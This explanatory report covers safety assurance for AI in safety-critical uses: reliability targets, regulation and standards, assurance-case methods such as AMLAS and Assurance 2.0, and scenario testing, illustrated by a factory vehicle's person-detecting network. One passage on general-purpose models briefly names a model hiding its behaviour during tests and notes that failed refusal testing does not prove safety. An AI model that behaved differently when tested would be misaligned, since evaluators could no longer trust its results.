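The camera alone misses people at a rate of 4 × 10⁻⁴ an hour, which is 40 times too frequent even for SIL 1. The camera and scanner together miss one thousandth as many, or 4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour, which is within level *d*. The detection function as a whole therefore has to meet level *d*, but the requirement on the network itself is very low.

Certification to level *d* covers faults in the scanner itself, and a certified scanner has fewer than one dangerous fault per million hours. The factory's scanner fails to stop the vehicle in time once in 1,000 encounters, or about once in 500 hours, almost always because the person appeared too late. No device certificate counts those cases, so certification would not show how reliably the scanner stops the vehicle in time.

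### When the AI only gives advice

Many early uses of AI in dangerous industries are advisory. For nuclear plants, Adelard lists programs that look for anomalies in inspection images or predict when a component will need maintenance. A large share of the proposals are for design and maintenance, where someone may have time to check the output before acting on it.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) proposed that a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs. If an organisation relies on an output in a safety-related activity without that verification, the tool should meet requirements proportionate to the risk. EASA also warned that having a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, because people may trust the system too much or too little.

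An advisory tool can cross this line without any change to its software. The shutdown valve that sticks once in 50 years fails on 1 demand in 1,200 if the plant tests it every month. If the plant also installs a program to predict faults and keeps testing monthly, the program's errors don't raise that rate. But if the managers come to trust the program enough to test the valve only once a year, the valve would fail on 1 demand in 100 without the program. To restore the old rate, the program has to catch 11 of every 12 faults as soon as they occur, so it now has a reliability requirement of about 92%, which it did not have when the managers bought it.

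### Why the figures cannot be read across

Differences in units account for most of the 100,000-fold gap between a nuclear requirement of 1 failure in 10,000 demands and aviation's 10⁻⁹ per hour. If the reactor needs its protection system once a year, 1 failure in 10,000 demands means one failure in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Adding a second, truly independent system that failed once in 1,000 demands would lower the rate to about 10⁻¹¹ per hour. The choice of unit also matters within aviation, since 10⁻⁹ per hour is a 1 in 100 million chance of failure over a ten-hour flight.

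The figures also cover different shares of the total risk. The aviation figure of 10⁻⁹ per hour applies to one failure condition out of about a hundred, so the allowance for all of them together is 10⁻⁷ per hour. The road figure includes every cause of death. American roads have recently seen about 1.2 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, which at an average of 30 mph is nearly 4 deaths in 10 million hours. This is about four times the total aviation allowance. Comparing it with the 10⁻⁹ for a single failure condition would wrongly suggest that regulators want aircraft to be several hundred times safer than cars.

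Software makes the comparison even harder. The car industry's 10⁻⁸ and the calculated part of a SIL describe random hardware faults, and under the medical standard, manufacturers assume that the software fails. In aviation, the 10⁻⁹ applies to the whole failure condition, including any contribution from software, but nobody measures that contribution. A manufacturer that promises a neural network "to aviation standards" may therefore be promising a failure rate that airliner software has never had to demonstrate.

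### Good practice or independent checks

Western aviation authorities judge software mainly by how its developers made it. Their standard, called DO-178C in the United States and ED-12C in Europe, sorts software into levels from A to E by the consequence of failure. A developer must meet 71 objectives at level A but only 26 at level D. At level A, engineers trace every requirement to code and all code back to requirements. They also run tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The standard assigns no failure probability to the finished program, so the safety calculation doesn't include one.

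The approach has a good record in airliners, where software has rarely caused an accident by departing from its requirements. MCAS met its requirements, but they were wrong. Engineers have no such detailed requirements to trace for a neural network, as EASA acknowledges. The tests of conditions also become nearly worthless, because the program that runs a network consists mainly of multiplications and additions and has few decisions. A handful of images can exercise all of its code without showing whether the network recognises people.

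The UK's nuclear regulator, ONR, also wants good development practice, but does not accept it alone. Parkes (2022), in *Regulatory expectations for justification of COTS devices in the UK*, describes a justification with two legs. The first, production excellence, demonstrates excellence in every aspect of production, from the first specification to the commissioned system. For the second, independent confidence-building measures, people outside the production team assess the software with different methods. The operator has to make up for any gaps in the first leg with further work. ONR's current guide for inspectors, *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), has no technical changes from the previous issue and is due for a major review in December 2026.

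The second leg is needed because even a careful team that misunderstands a requirement will probably repeat the misunderstanding in both its code and its tests. Outsiders who analyse the finished program with their own tools are more likely to notice it. They can also run the program on many randomly chosen demands that resemble real ones and infer a failure probability from the results. The 2011 revision of EDF Energy's (2012) safety report for a new reactor added a section on both legs, including this kind of statistical testing. Research for ONR has since recommended guidance on how these independent measures can help produce realistic failure data for a plant's overall risk model. The British approach can therefore assign software a failure probability, which the aviation approach does not do.

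A neural network does poorly on the first leg, production excellence, because that leg starts with a specification. It does somewhat better on the second. Statistical testing doesn't depend on understanding the program, so it works on a network as well as on ordinary code, provided the test images are a fair sample of those the camera will capture in use. But tools that examine source code line by line are of little use on trained values. Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning in service, because the developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe.

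AI is also entering nuclear plants less visibly, through ordinary commercial devices that operators buy, such as sensors with small computers inside. Adelard expects these devices to contain more and more code written by language models. Operators may not know that a device contains such code, and will find it harder to show how carefully its software was developed.

### The same network in three places

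Suppose a company offers its person-detecting network to the tow-vehicle factory, a railway and a taxi firm, and the network misses 1 person in 5,000 encounters in all three settings. Real performance would vary with the setting, but holding it constant shows how much the requirement varies.

In the factory, the network only just meets the limit, provided the supplier can show that the scanner is independent and the 1 in 5,000 figure is accurate. The conventional parts can follow the machinery standards.

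The railway wants the network to monitor a level crossing and hold the signal at red if someone is still on the track after the barriers close, which happens 12 times a year. The network would miss someone about once in 417 years. With 8,760 hours in a year, that is 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ misses per hour. If nothing else would stop the train, the European target for an accident that could kill a few people is 10⁻⁷ per hour, so the network misses people nearly three times too often. The railway could add a radar, but it would still have to convince an independent assessor, who will ask how the developers controlled the design of the network and will not accept test results alone.

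The taxi firm runs 1,000 driverless cars, and each encounters a person in its path 20 times a day. The network would miss four people a day across the fleet. That breaks no numerical limit in UN rules, but nobody could plausibly call it the performance of a competent and careful driver. The firm would need other sensors to detect almost all of the people the network misses, and its safety case would have to cover the whole car in every condition in which it may drive.

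### AI-specific rules at the end of 2026

Driverless cars have the most advanced AI-specific rules. On 24 June 2026, the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and eight others voted to establish a Global Technical Regulation, according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Each country has to bring it into its own law before it binds drivers or manufacturers. Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not adopt the text as it stands. A parallel regulation, for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals, was still a draft in early December. Under the notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July, it takes effect after six months, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

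European Union law already requires manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life. Britain's consultation on its safety principles closed on 9 September, and BIBA (2026), the insurance brokers' association, expects the final version to go before Parliament in 2027.

The car industry also has a document on AI, ISO/PAS 8800, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024). It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. It is a publicly available specification, which is more provisional than a full standard, and ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. On 7 October, ISO registered two new projects to replace it, one for vocabulary and concepts and one for general requirements. Projects at this stage commonly take about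 three years to finish.

Aviation has detailed proposals but no finished standard for machine learning. EASA published its first proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, partly in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) quotes the agency as saying the specifications are meant to allow "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". The agency promised a second proposal in 2026 to carry the framework into the rules for each part of aviation. In June 2026, it also released the third issue of its technical guidance for comment (EASA, 2026). Earlier issues covered AI that assists people or works under their oversight, and the new one extends to systems that may operate with no human present.

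The industry's own standard for machine learning in aircraft, ED-324, has taken longer. American and European committees began joint work on it in 2019. In August 2025, slides from the two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. The target has since moved to 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the document as a draft, with supporting information and use cases to follow in 2027.

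For industry in general, ISO/IEC (2024) published TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety that gives guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, will set requirements. According to the German standards body DIN, they cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard an AI system, and AI that helps engineers develop or verify safety functions. The factory's scanner belongs to the second group. The committee vote on the part with worked examples closed in April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed that part as a committee draft. Meanwhile, IET advises developers to justify AI against the principles of the existing standards, using other techniques where the usual ones do not work, and to take a precautionary approach where the consequences could be severe.

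The UK's medicines and devices regulator (MHRA) published *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* on 10 September 2026. A hospital doctor and a general practitioner chaired the commission, which drew on surveys, public discussions and expert groups. Its recommendations cover regulation in proportion to risk over a product's whole life, responsibility across the health system, and transparency. The chairs write that people now ask how the health service should use AI rather than whether it should, and that patients consistently want human oversight. The recommendations are for a future framework and do not themselves change the law, so a manufacturer bringing a diagnostic program to market in December 2026 still has to satisfy the existing rules for medical devices.

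## Write the argument before running the tests

Before its vehicles drive themselves, the factory could mount the camera network on tow tractors with human drivers, record several months of encounters and decide afterwards what the recordings show. Suppose the network detects the person in all 15,000 encounters, but in six of them only when the tractor is too close to stop. The miss rate is zero if the team counts these late detections as successes, but 1 in 2,500, twice the limit of 1 in 5,000, if it counts them as misses. If the team chooses after seeing the results, with a delivery date approaching, it has a strong reason to count them as successes.

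If the team has already written down the claim that the network detects people in time for the vehicle to stop, it has to count six late detections as six misses. The team may still change the argument as results come in, but it should record every change and the reason for it, so that a reviewer can tell whether the team weakened a claim just after a bad result.

Writing the argument first also shows which necessary tests nobody has planned. The factory's injury calculation depends on how often the scanner fails when the network has missed someone. To support a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 from ordinary driving, the factory would need about 3,000 such misses with no scanner failures. A network at its limit misses 10 people a year, so this would take 300 years. A team that knows this at the start can plan tests with dummies instead.

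In traditional safety engineering, much of the work comes before the tests. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the process into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what it must do, look for hazards, write safety requirements and check that these deal with every hazard. They don't verify that the system meets its requirements until the seventh. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no modern aircraft accident has come from a failure of verification. They trace the failures to the step where engineers check the requirements, as with MCAS on the 737 MAX. Verification is harder for neural networks, but testing them against a wrong requirement would be just as misleading.

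### From the top claim to the evidence

The top claim has to name the system, its use and its operating conditions. The factory's claim is that the vehicles do not seriously injure people on this site while towing carts along marked routes at up to 2 metres per second. If the managers later want the vehicles to cross an outdoor yard in the rain, they need a new claim and more evidence.

Sub-claims break the top claim into statements precise enough for a test result to contradict. For each sub-claim, the team writes down the evidence it plans to collect. It also lists its assumptions (statements it relies on without supporting them in this part of the case) and names someone to check each one.

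Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a rectangle holds a goal, the notation's word for a claim. A parallelogram below it holds the strategy for splitting the goal into smaller ones, and a circle at the bottom holds a solution, meaning an item of evidence. Context, assumptions and justifications sit at the side. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) also describes a symbol for goals that still lack support, which lets a team draw the whole tree before testing and see what evidence it still needs.

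The other common notation, Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), has only three main kinds of box. An argument box sits between a claim and its support, where the author has to explain why the support is good enough. GSN makes assumptions more visible, but it lets authors connect a goal directly to its sub-goals without a strategy, so it's easier to leave the reasoning out. Either notation can express the same argument, and a table is enough for a short branch.

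### One branch for the factory vehicle

| | Claim | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The vehicles do not seriously injure people on this site. | Claim 2, and a similar claim for every other hazard |
| 2 | Vehicles that fail to stop for people cause at most one serious injury in 1,000 years. | Claims 3 to 6, multiplied together |
| 3 | The vehicles meet people in their path at most 50,000 times a year. | Counts made on the site |
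| 4 | The network misses at most 1 person in 5,000. | Claim 7 |
| 5 | The scanner fails for at most 1 in 1,000 of the people the network misses. | Deliberate tests in situations that are hard for the network |
| 6 | When nothing stops the vehicle, at most 1 encounter in 10 causes a serious injury. | Injury records for vehicles of similar weight and speed |
| 7 | In a silent trial of 15,000 encounters, the network detected everyone in time to stop. | Recordings, checked against a separate log of where people were |

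Claim 7 is a prediction until the trial is over. The number 15,000 comes from claim 4. If the network missed more than 1 person in 5,000, it would have less than a 5% chance of missing no one in 15,000 independent, typical encounters. Ten tractors that each meet 20 people a day would have 15,000 encounters in 75 working days.

Claim 2 also assumes that brake failures add almost nothing to the risk. If the factory has to reserve half of the allowance for the brakes, the limit in claim 4 halves and the trial has to last twice as long, which is better to learn before the trial than after it.

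### Making each step follow

Someone could accept every line of support in the table and still doubt the conclusion. In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby proposed a stricter kind of assurance case to address this. Each step must be deductive where possible, meaning that a claim must be true if the claims supporting it are true. An inductive step, which only makes the claim likely, is a last resort.

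Assurance 2.0 has five kinds of step, and the factory's branch uses them all. Concretion gives a vague claim an exact meaning. For example, "do not seriously injure" becomes a maximum number of injuries in 1,000 years. Decomposition splits a claim into parts, here one for each hazard. Calculation derives one number from others. Substitution replaces a claim about one thing with a claim about something equivalent, so a claim about driverless vehicles might become one about tractors with drivers. Evidence incorporation connects a record to a statement of what it measured.

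A step in the argument usually needs a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step is valid. The split by hazard is valid only if the list of hazards is complete. The move from the trial to driverless operation is valid only if people behave the same way around vehicles with and without a driver. They may not, because a pedestrian can make eye contact with a driver before stepping out.

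Assurance 2.0 also separates what a test measured from what the result means. "The network missed nobody in 15,000 recorded encounters" is a fact about some recordings, while claim 4 is about everyone the vehicles will meet. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging the strength of this connection with measures such as:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the result if the claim is true ÷ probability of the result if it is false)

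In a quick test of 100 crossings, a network that misses 1 person in 5,000 would have a 98% chance of making no misses, and a network that misses ten times as many would have an 82% chance. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.2 and its logarithm is close to zero, so a perfect score would hardly distinguish the two networks. The team can work this out before running the test.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety cases need more than deduction. They also need statistics, analogy, generalisation from tests and reasoning from a failure back to its likely cause. One of its examples is an argument that a new diagnostic tool is safe because hospitals have used a similar one safely for two years and only the interface has changed. Under Assurance 2.0, this argument would also need a side-claim that the new interface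 cannot affect safety. Stating that claim shows a reviewer what to question, since a confusing screen can lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis.

A team doesn't have to write every branch of the argument from scratch. Assurance 2.0 includes reusable sub-cases, called theories, for particular parts or methods, and Bloomfield and Rushby want standards bodies to publish these instead of guidelines. A scanner manufacturer could supply one for the factory to adapt. But Paterson and colleagues warn that a reused argument can be dangerous in a setting it does not fit.

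### Two defeaters and their answers

People writing an assurance case tend to look for evidence that they are right, so Assurance 2.0 requires a systematic search for defeaters. In a set of templates written for Dstl, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting defeaters, which are reasons to doubt its support. They held two workshops with defence staff and outside experts to look for defeaters. They list 18 for a machine-learning sensor, including unrepresentative data, trials that leave out critical situations and performance measures that do not measure safety.

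In the factory, someone points out that the network may miss more people at night, and that the planned trial takes place only during the day. Suppose a tenth of all encounters happen at night and the network misses 1 person in 400 then. Those misses alone amount to 1 in 4,000 encounters overall, which is over the limit even if the network misses no one by day. The factory could plan for 1,500 of the trial's 15,000 encounters to take place at night. A network with that night-time miss rate would then have a 98% chance of missing at least one person during the trial. Alternatively, the factory could run the vehicles only by day and write that restriction into the top claim.

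The second defeater is that the trial may not detect every miss. Reviewers who watch recordings from the same camera may overlook a person in the shadows whom the network also missed. The factory therefore gives everyone on the routes a radio tag during the 75-day trial, and a separate system logs who was near each tractor. Visitors without tags would still leave some doubt, so the factory keeps them off the routes until the trial ends.

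*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that the team must defeat each defeater, reduce it or openly accept what remains as residual doubt. If the doubt is significant and the team can neither remove nor reduce it, the case has failed. The paper applies this rule to a published example about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks, which includes the claim that monitoring will detect every new kind of attack within a day. The example includes a defeater against the evidence for this claim but does not explain whether anyone will resolve it.

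Assurance 2.0 sets no limit on how much residual doubt is acceptable, so each team has to propose its own. Counting resolved defeaters is a poor substitute for a limit. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score written as 9|10 when the team has resolved nine of ten defeaters, but nobody has defined how much confidence each one adds. The unresolved defeater could be a serious one, such as a doubt about how the system performs on the night shift.

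### Six stages for the network

Claim 4 is about the network alone, and a trial at the end is not enough to support it. The University of York's method for this part of the case is called AMLAS. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages that run alongside development, each with a GSN argument template for the team to fill in. After a bad result at any stage, the team may have to return to an earlier one. Paterson and colleagues work through the method for a car's stop-sign detector.

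Stage 1 sets the safety scope. The team starts with the whole system's safety requirements and descriptions of the system, its environment and the component. It must then produce the component's safety requirements and the first piece of the argument. Hawkins and colleagues tell teams to allow for anything that shares the component's work, such as a conventional backup or a human overseer. The stop-sign detector has to find signs within 80 metres in 95% of camera frames, report a sign that isn't there in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. These figures can be judged only alongside the description of the whole car. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would mean a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the brake controller has to wait for several detections before it acts.

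In stage 2, engineers turn the safety requirements into requirements they can measure on the network. They must also show that the new requirements fully capture the original ones, either through expert review or by simulating a system that meets the new requirements. Under AMLAS, these requirements must cover both performance and robustness, meaning performance that holds up as conditions vary. The stop-sign network needs a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and how closely the network's boxes fit the signs. It must maintain that score in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and when signs are damaged or half hidden. Paterson and colleagues warn that a single number rarely captures safety. With a combined score, better-fitting boxes could offset more missed signs, so the factory should keep a separate requirement for missed and late detections.

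In Stage 3, the team must produce written requirements for the data, separate data sets for development, internal testing and verification, a log of how it made those sets, and the results of checking them. The data should be relevant to the place of use, accurately labelled and balanced between classes, and should cover the full range of conditions. In the example, the photographs come from Germany, so the team removes signs that British roads do not have. It also adds synthetic images because too few photographs show heavy rain. Complete coverage soon requires a lot of data. The example's levels of rain, fog, glare, lighting, obstruction and damage give 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some may never occur.

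Stage 4, model learning, must produce the trained network, its internal test results and a log of every design decision with the reason for it. Developers can change the training to reduce a known hazard. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that recommends doses of a drug to raise the blood pressure of patients with sepsis. It recommended a sudden large change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. After the researchers added a penalty for such changes and retrained the program, the figure fell to 8%, which is still more than twice the clinicians' rate. A full safety case would need either another safeguard, such as a cap on dose changes, or a good reason to accept the difference.

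In stage 5, verification, people independent of the developers test the network on data the developers have not used. They must report the results and justify why the data were adequate. AMLAS recommends making these data harder than normal, for example by combining fog, poor light and a half-hidden sign in one image. This helps find faults, but the miss rate on unusually hard images does not measure the miss rate on the site. The factory therefore needs two tests, one on its 15,000 typical encounters to support the figure of 1 in 5,000, and one on a separate collection of difficult encounters to find blind spots.

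In stage 6, deployment, the team must produce test results from the real hardware, a plan for monitoring the network in use, and a log of assumptions about the hardware, the sensors, the supporting software and the network's inputs. The car in the example has a small computer that stores the network's values less precisely, so the team repeats the verification tests on that computer. After monitoring, a team may have to return to stage 1. When hospitals began to use a system for diagnosing prostate cancer, its developers found that it could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard that was not on their list.

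AMLAS gives a team the structure of an argument but not the numbers to put in it. Paterson and colleagues say it is still an open question how to define precise safety metrics for machine learning, or how to justify data requirements on safety grounds. They designed the method mainly for networks trained on labelled examples, not for large language models.

### The case around the network

A network can pass all six stages and still be installed in a badly designed vehicle, so Habli and colleagues place the AMLAS case inside a larger one, the BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument.

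The top level is an ethics argument that the benefits, the remaining risks and any limits on people's freedom are fairly shared. One of its claims is that no group bears the risk without any of the benefit. In the factory, the company saves on drivers' wages while people on foot risk a collision, so the managers have to show what those people gain. Habli and colleagues admit that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements like these.

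The system safety argument comes below it and covers the hazards, the safeguards, human oversight and what happens when the system leaves its operating conditions. Most of the factory's table belongs here. For a satellite system that detects wildfires, false alerts are also a hazard, because they send firefighters away from real fires. The system has to find 95% of the active fires the satellite captures, warn the emergency services within three hours of a fire starting, and raise no more false alerts than the existing service, which averages 52 a month.

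The argument about the AI model is the lowest level of the assurance case. AMLAS provides this argument for models built for one purpose, but general-purpose models need a different one. Links between the parts let a reviewer trace a possible injury down to the training data, or a bad test result up to a possible injury. For example, if the network fails at night, the factory can work out how this affects the injury rate and decide whether to improve the scanner or stop driving after dark.

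### When nobody has specified what the model is for

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the developer of a general-purpose model can hardly begin the first five of their eight steps, because the surroundings, requirements and hazards depend on the application. The companies that build products on the model have to carry out those steps.

Developers of these models have therefore argued mainly from capability. They try to show that a model cannot do something dangerous, that controls would stop it, or that it can be trusted not to. Habli and colleagues accept that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests, are worrying in any setting. But they still want a safety assessment once someone chooses a use, because whether a model's knowledge leads to harm also depends on who uses it and what else those users have.

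Lee and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies and designed templates for AI safety cases. The templates start from narrower claims instead of a full specification. A team might claim that a model is safe only for authorised staff working with text from internal sources, that the surrounding software stops the model from reaching the internet, or that the model itself refuses dangerous requests. The evidence for these claims differs greatly in strength. An engineer can inspect the internet connection, but people testing refusals have to try hard to make the model misbehave, and their failure doesn't prove that nobody else will succeed.

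Nobody can list a new model's abilities in advance, so one template makes discovering new risks part of the case. When testers find one, the team works out the cause, fixes it, tests again and adds the results to the argument. Another template is for cases with several safety thresholds that may conflict. The team must declare how it will combine them before it sees the results, for the same reason that the factory has to decide early what counts as a miss.

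Many tasks have no correct answer, so the team compares the AI with the current way of working. Lee and colleagues did this for government tenders, where two people normally score each bid. Their pilot replaced one of the two with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic tenders, the inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% for a human paired with the AI and 3.0% for two humans. The researchers concluded that the new arrangement was no worse.

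This conclusion depends on how the researchers set the limit. They compared the 2.8% with a limit of 5%, but a claim of "no worse than before" is about the difference between the two arrangements. A limit of 5 percentage points on that difference would let inconsistency rise from 3% to 8%, which few people would call no worse. An AI that shared a reviewer's prejudices would also agree with that reviewer more often, so agreement doesn't show that the decisions are right. The researchers also measured fairness and the quality of the written justifications, and a claim that the process is "at least as safe, fair, and reliable" depends on those results as much as on the consistency figures.

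A finished assurance case goes out of date when the system is updated. Aircraft software stays fixed after certification, but the supplier of a language model may change it without telling the companies that use it. To deal with such changes, Lee and colleagues' template requires a controlled release process, a comparison with an earlier version or another system, and continuous measurements with limits set in advance. At most a tenth of the studies they reviewed linked their claims to monitoring in use.

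Comparing each version only with the one before it can hide a gradual decline. If every update may be 2% worse than the last, ten updates can make the system 22% worse without any of them failing the comparison. A very small test will also rarely find a significant difference, even when there is one. The team should therefore keep comparing new versions with the version in its original assurance case and, before the supplier releases the next update, decide how large the test must be.

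## Choose the scenarios and rank them by consequence

About five times a year, someone at the factory lies on a vehicle route, perhaps after a fall or to reach under a rack. The planned trial of 15,000 encounters covers less than a third of a year's traffic, so it would probably include only one or two of these people. A network that missed one in ten of them would usually complete the trial without missing anyone. The factory therefore has to stage such encounters, and it needs a list of scenarios, each describing a situation to test, its starting conditions and the events that follow.

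### From a hazard to a test case

The team begins by listing the operating conditions. The vehicles travel indoors on marked routes at up to 2 metres per second, by day and night, past racks that block the view. They encounter employees and visitors, some in high-visibility clothing. The tests can vary any of these conditions, but they will probably omit any that the team did not list.

Next, the team asks how each hazard could arise in these conditions. If the hazard is a vehicle that does not brake in time, the prompt "too late" might suggest a worker who steps out from behind a rack, and "none" might suggest a person on the floor whom the network does not recognise.

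The team then makes each description more exact. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios for Safety Assurance*, distinguish three levels of detail:

- A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a worker steps out from behind a rack in front of a vehicle".
- A logical scenario gives each parameter a range. The worker appears 1 to 6 metres ahead, the vehicle travels at 0.5 to 2 metres per second, and the light varies from a dim corridor to a bright office. Clothing and posture vary too.
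- A concrete scenario fixes every value. A crouching worker in dark overalls appears 2.6 metres ahead of a vehicle at full speed in dim light.

Some concrete cases are much harder than others. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) grades cases by difficulty for driverless cars, using 11,701 recordings of one vehicle cutting in ahead of another. The gap between the vehicles and their difference in speed define each case. From these, the researchers calculated how hard the rear car must brake to avoid a collision. They called a case high-risk if fewer than 1% of the human drivers had braked that hard, and infeasible if none had.

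Liu and colleagues leave out infeasible cases, since no driver could pass them. The factory should also leave such cases out of the network's tests but keep them on its list of hazards. A vehicle at full speed needs 2 metres to stop, so even perfect detection will not save someone who steps out 1.5 metres ahead. Protecting that person requires a barrier or a lower speed limit.

### Six scenarios for the factory vehicle

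The table ranks six scenarios by the worst likely injury, then by how far the victim would recover, then by how many people the vehicle could hurt.

| Scenario | Worst likely injury | Recovery | People exposed | Parameters to vary | How to test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A person lies on the route | Death | None | 1 | Position, clothing, light | Dummy |
| 2. A worker steps out from behind a rack | Crushing against the rack | Partial | 1 | Distance, speed, posture | Simulation, then dummy |
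| 3. Visitors cross in a group and hide one another | Broken bones | Usually full | Up to 6 | Number, spacing, walking speed | Simulation, then several dummies |
| 4. A worker in reflective clothing crosses at night | Broken bones | Usually full | 1 | Clothing, light, distance | People in front of a parked vehicle, then dummy |
| 5. The vehicle brakes for nothing and drops its load | Bruises | Full | 1 or 2 | Speed, load, glare | Loaded vehicle on an empty track |
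| 6. A worker crosses an open aisle by day | Bruises, as the worker usually sees the vehicle | Full | 1 | Distance, walking speed | People, during the silent trial |

Many companies score each factor from 1 to 5 and multiply the scores, but this can rank several broken legs above a death. The person on the floor might score 5 for severity, 1 for the number of people and 5 for irreversibility, which makes 25. The visitors might score 3, 5 and 2, which makes 30. A fixed order of priorities is easier to explain and to challenge.

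The ranking determines how many tests each scenario gets and at which stage of the trials the factory may allow it to happen with real people. It leaves out how often each scenario occurs. Including frequency would move the scenario with a person on the floor towards the bottom, even though ordinary operation tests it least. The team uses frequency later, when it calculates a failure rate.

People can take part when the vehicle cannot hurt them, as in the silent trial, where a driver controls the tractor. For scenario 4, the factory can ask 200 employees to stand in their own workwear in front of a parked vehicle, which gives more variety than a few dummies. Simulation suits scenarios 2 and 3, where the result depends on thousands of combinations of distance, speed and spacing. Dummies are for tests in which a real vehicle has to move towards a person. Liu and colleagues mounted a dummy child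 and a dummy car, each on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. A Tesla Model 3 passed all ten of their test cases, but ten is far too few to reveal a rare failure.

Scenario 4 is on the list because of a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. According to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), clothes that make people stand out to drivers may hide them from automatic braking systems. The institute drove three cars at 25 mph towards a dummy crossing in the dark or in dim light. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of runs and the Mazda CX-5 in 88%, as Zino reports in *High-Visibility Clothing Thwarts Crash Avoidance Systems*. Neither car slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips. The Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in all but one run. The CR-V had earlier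 earned an "advanced" rating in the institute's standard night test, in which the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, according to the insurance trade magazine Carrier Management (2025).

### Where scenarios come from

A hazard analysis can include events that have never happened, but only if someone at the meeting thinks of them. Systematic methods produce longer lists. One of these, STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), identifies ways a control system could act unsafely. Hodge and colleagues note that few of the scenarios it produces are unusual enough to lie at the edge of the operating conditions.

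Incident records show what has hurt people. The factory's records come from tractors with drivers, so they contain no mistakes that only a neural network would make. They also omit most cases where the person jumped clear. In driving research, testers usually choose scenario parameters themselves instead of taking them from crash records, according to *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026).

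Recordings from ordinary operation show how people move and how often each situation occurs, but they contain few dangerous events. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2025) notes that even very large driving datasets contain few such events.

A team can also focus too much on unusual events. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that over 90% of crashes involving automated vehicles happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A scenario list without ordinary situations would have missed most of those crashes. The figure does not show that ordinary conditions are riskier per mile, because most driving happens in them.

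Automated search can find failures that people would not think of. A program runs a simulation, measures how close the system came to failing, and uses the result to choose the next case. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tried this on the driving software of a commercial truck by adding errors to its estimate of where a nearby vehicle was. Random errors caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. One search method caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, and another in nine of 300. The first kept finding variations on the same pattern of errors, while the second found more varied and more plausible ones. Both methods could vary only the parameters the researchers had chosen. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026) said that similar methods work poorly when a scenario has many parameters.

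Language models are the newest source of test scenarios. Hodge and colleagues used one model to write obstacle layouts for a simulated robot and a second to criticise them, then fed the simulation results back to the first. They ran 512 of these layouts 50 times each and compared them with two sets of 512 random layouts. The robot failed more often on the model's layouts, but those layouts covered less of the space. The model tended to use eight compass directions. It usually chose the maximum number of obstacles and sometimes exceeded it, despite clear instructions. The researchers recommend using random and model-written scenarios together. At the factory, a supervisor who knows the site should also remove impossible scenarios.

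### What coverage means

Coverage is the share of the listed possibilities that the tests include. Suppose scenario 2 has six distances, four speeds, four light levels, four kinds of clothing and three postures, which makes 6 × 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 1,152 concrete cases. A team that cannot stage them all might aim to include every pair of values, such as each posture in each light level. It can do this with 24 carefully chosen tests. But they include at most half of the 48 combinations of posture, clothing and light, so they could easily leave out a crouching worker in dark clothes in dim light. A claim of "full coverage" therefore means little unless the team specifies what it has covered.

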